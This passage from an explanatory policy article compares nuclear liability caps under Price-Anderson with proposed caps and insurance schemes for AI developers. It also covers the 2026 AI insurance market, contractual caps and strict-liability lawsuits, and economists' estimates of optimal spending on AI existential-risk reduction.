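The total is about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

| Damage from an accident at one reactor | Private insurance | All reactor owners | Left to victims or the public |
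|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $0.3bn | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $0.5bn | $9.5bn | $0 |
| $90 billion | $0.5bn | $15.8bn | $73.7bn |

The case in the last row is plausible. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has caused more than $90 billion in damages. It involved three reactors, for which the American limit would be $47.8 billion. The largest American claim so far came from the Three Mile Island accident, which cost insurers about $71 million.

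The nuclear insurance system limits an owner's costs very effectively. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. After an accident, an owner would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year until it had covered its share.

The cap doesn't reduce the damage, so victims or taxpayers lose whatever it saves the owners. The shared layer also weakens the incentive to be careful, because the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same assessment as every other owner. But that owner would still lose a valuable reactor, and the other owners have good reason to watch for careless operators.

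Here is how a similar cap would affect the developer with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in harm:

| Arrangement | Most the developer can pay | Developer's expected yearly payment | Expected yearly harm left to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can pay for everything | $1tn | $1bn | $0 |
| Developer is worth $100 billion, with no cap | $100bn | $100m | $900m |
| Same developer, with a $16 billion cap | $16bn | $16m | $984m |

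The cap cuts the developer's expected cost by 84 percent and makes that cost easier to insure. But the developer would bear less than 2 percent of the expected harm, so other rules would have to provide nearly all of the incentive to be safe.

Supporters of Price-Anderson say it guarantees victims prompt compensation, and the industry considers it essential for building new reactors. Critics call it a subsidy. Weil thinks it's the wrong model for AI, because regulators know how to make reactors safe and nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe. CSIS favors a version for AI in which private insurance pays first, then an industry fund, then the government. It cites an insurance industry report that suggests about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. Fathom, which developed the IVO idea, sponsored the CSIS research.

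CSIS acknowledges that, unlike a nuclear accident, which happens at one known site, a fault in a popular AI model could harm thousands of businesses at once. The law would have to define in advance which losses count as a single catastrophe.

### Insurance and lawsuits in 2026

Developers can't yet buy nearly enough insurance to cover a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in late 2025, and the specialist AI policies that CSIS reviewed cover at most $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much isn't available anywhere. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

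If Congress required $10 billion of coverage tomorrow, it would probably stop new releases by every developer not rich enough to insure itself. A legislature could start with a smaller amount and raise it as the insurance market grows, but that would cover less of the risk at first.

Insurers are also removing AI coverage from ordinary business policies. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS reports that the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry about coverage is exaggerated, because existing policies already cover some AI claims and a separate market for AI insurance should develop, as one did for cyberattacks.

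Developers have capped part of their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. If a customer paid $1 million over that period and the model caused it $50 million in losses, the customer would bear $49 million. The cap doesn't apply to injured people who never signed the contract.

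Some officials want to make it easier to sue developers. Florida's June lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, includes a strict liability claim, according to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). The claim treats an AI model as a defective product. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called in the fall for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI. The EU, by contrast, withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

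In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability could discourage developers from releasing open models. A developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that anyone can download, so an insurer would probably charge much more to cover it. Whether discouraging a release is a flaw depends on how dangerous the model is.

### What society should spend in total

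Since no developer can pay for the damage from the worst outcomes, governments may have to decide how much safety is worth paying for. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tried to calculate the right amount of spending for society as a whole.

Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies spend to prevent one death. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person.

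The main version of the model assumes a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone, in a single event ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model gives no value to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range:

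| Changed assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Society also values one future generation | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend on reducing the risk is sometimes zero. Jones's approximate test multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years available, and the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of GDP. Some spending is justified if the result is above 1. In the main version, the result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent, the result would be 0.3, and society should spend nothing.

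Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose for the assumptions, and nobody has good evidence on how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes.

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similarly large figure. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if that risk is about 1 percent. They assume that the payments continue forever and eliminate the risk, whereas Jones assumes that spending only partly works.

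These estimates are far too high to be a useful limit on compliance costs. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so even 1 percent of that is $300 billion, or 30 times the $10 billion research budget in the earlier examples. The estimates also don't show who should pay. Jones suggests considering a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. Developers could plan for a tax more easily than for a lawsuit, but a careful developer would pay as much per chip as a reckless one.
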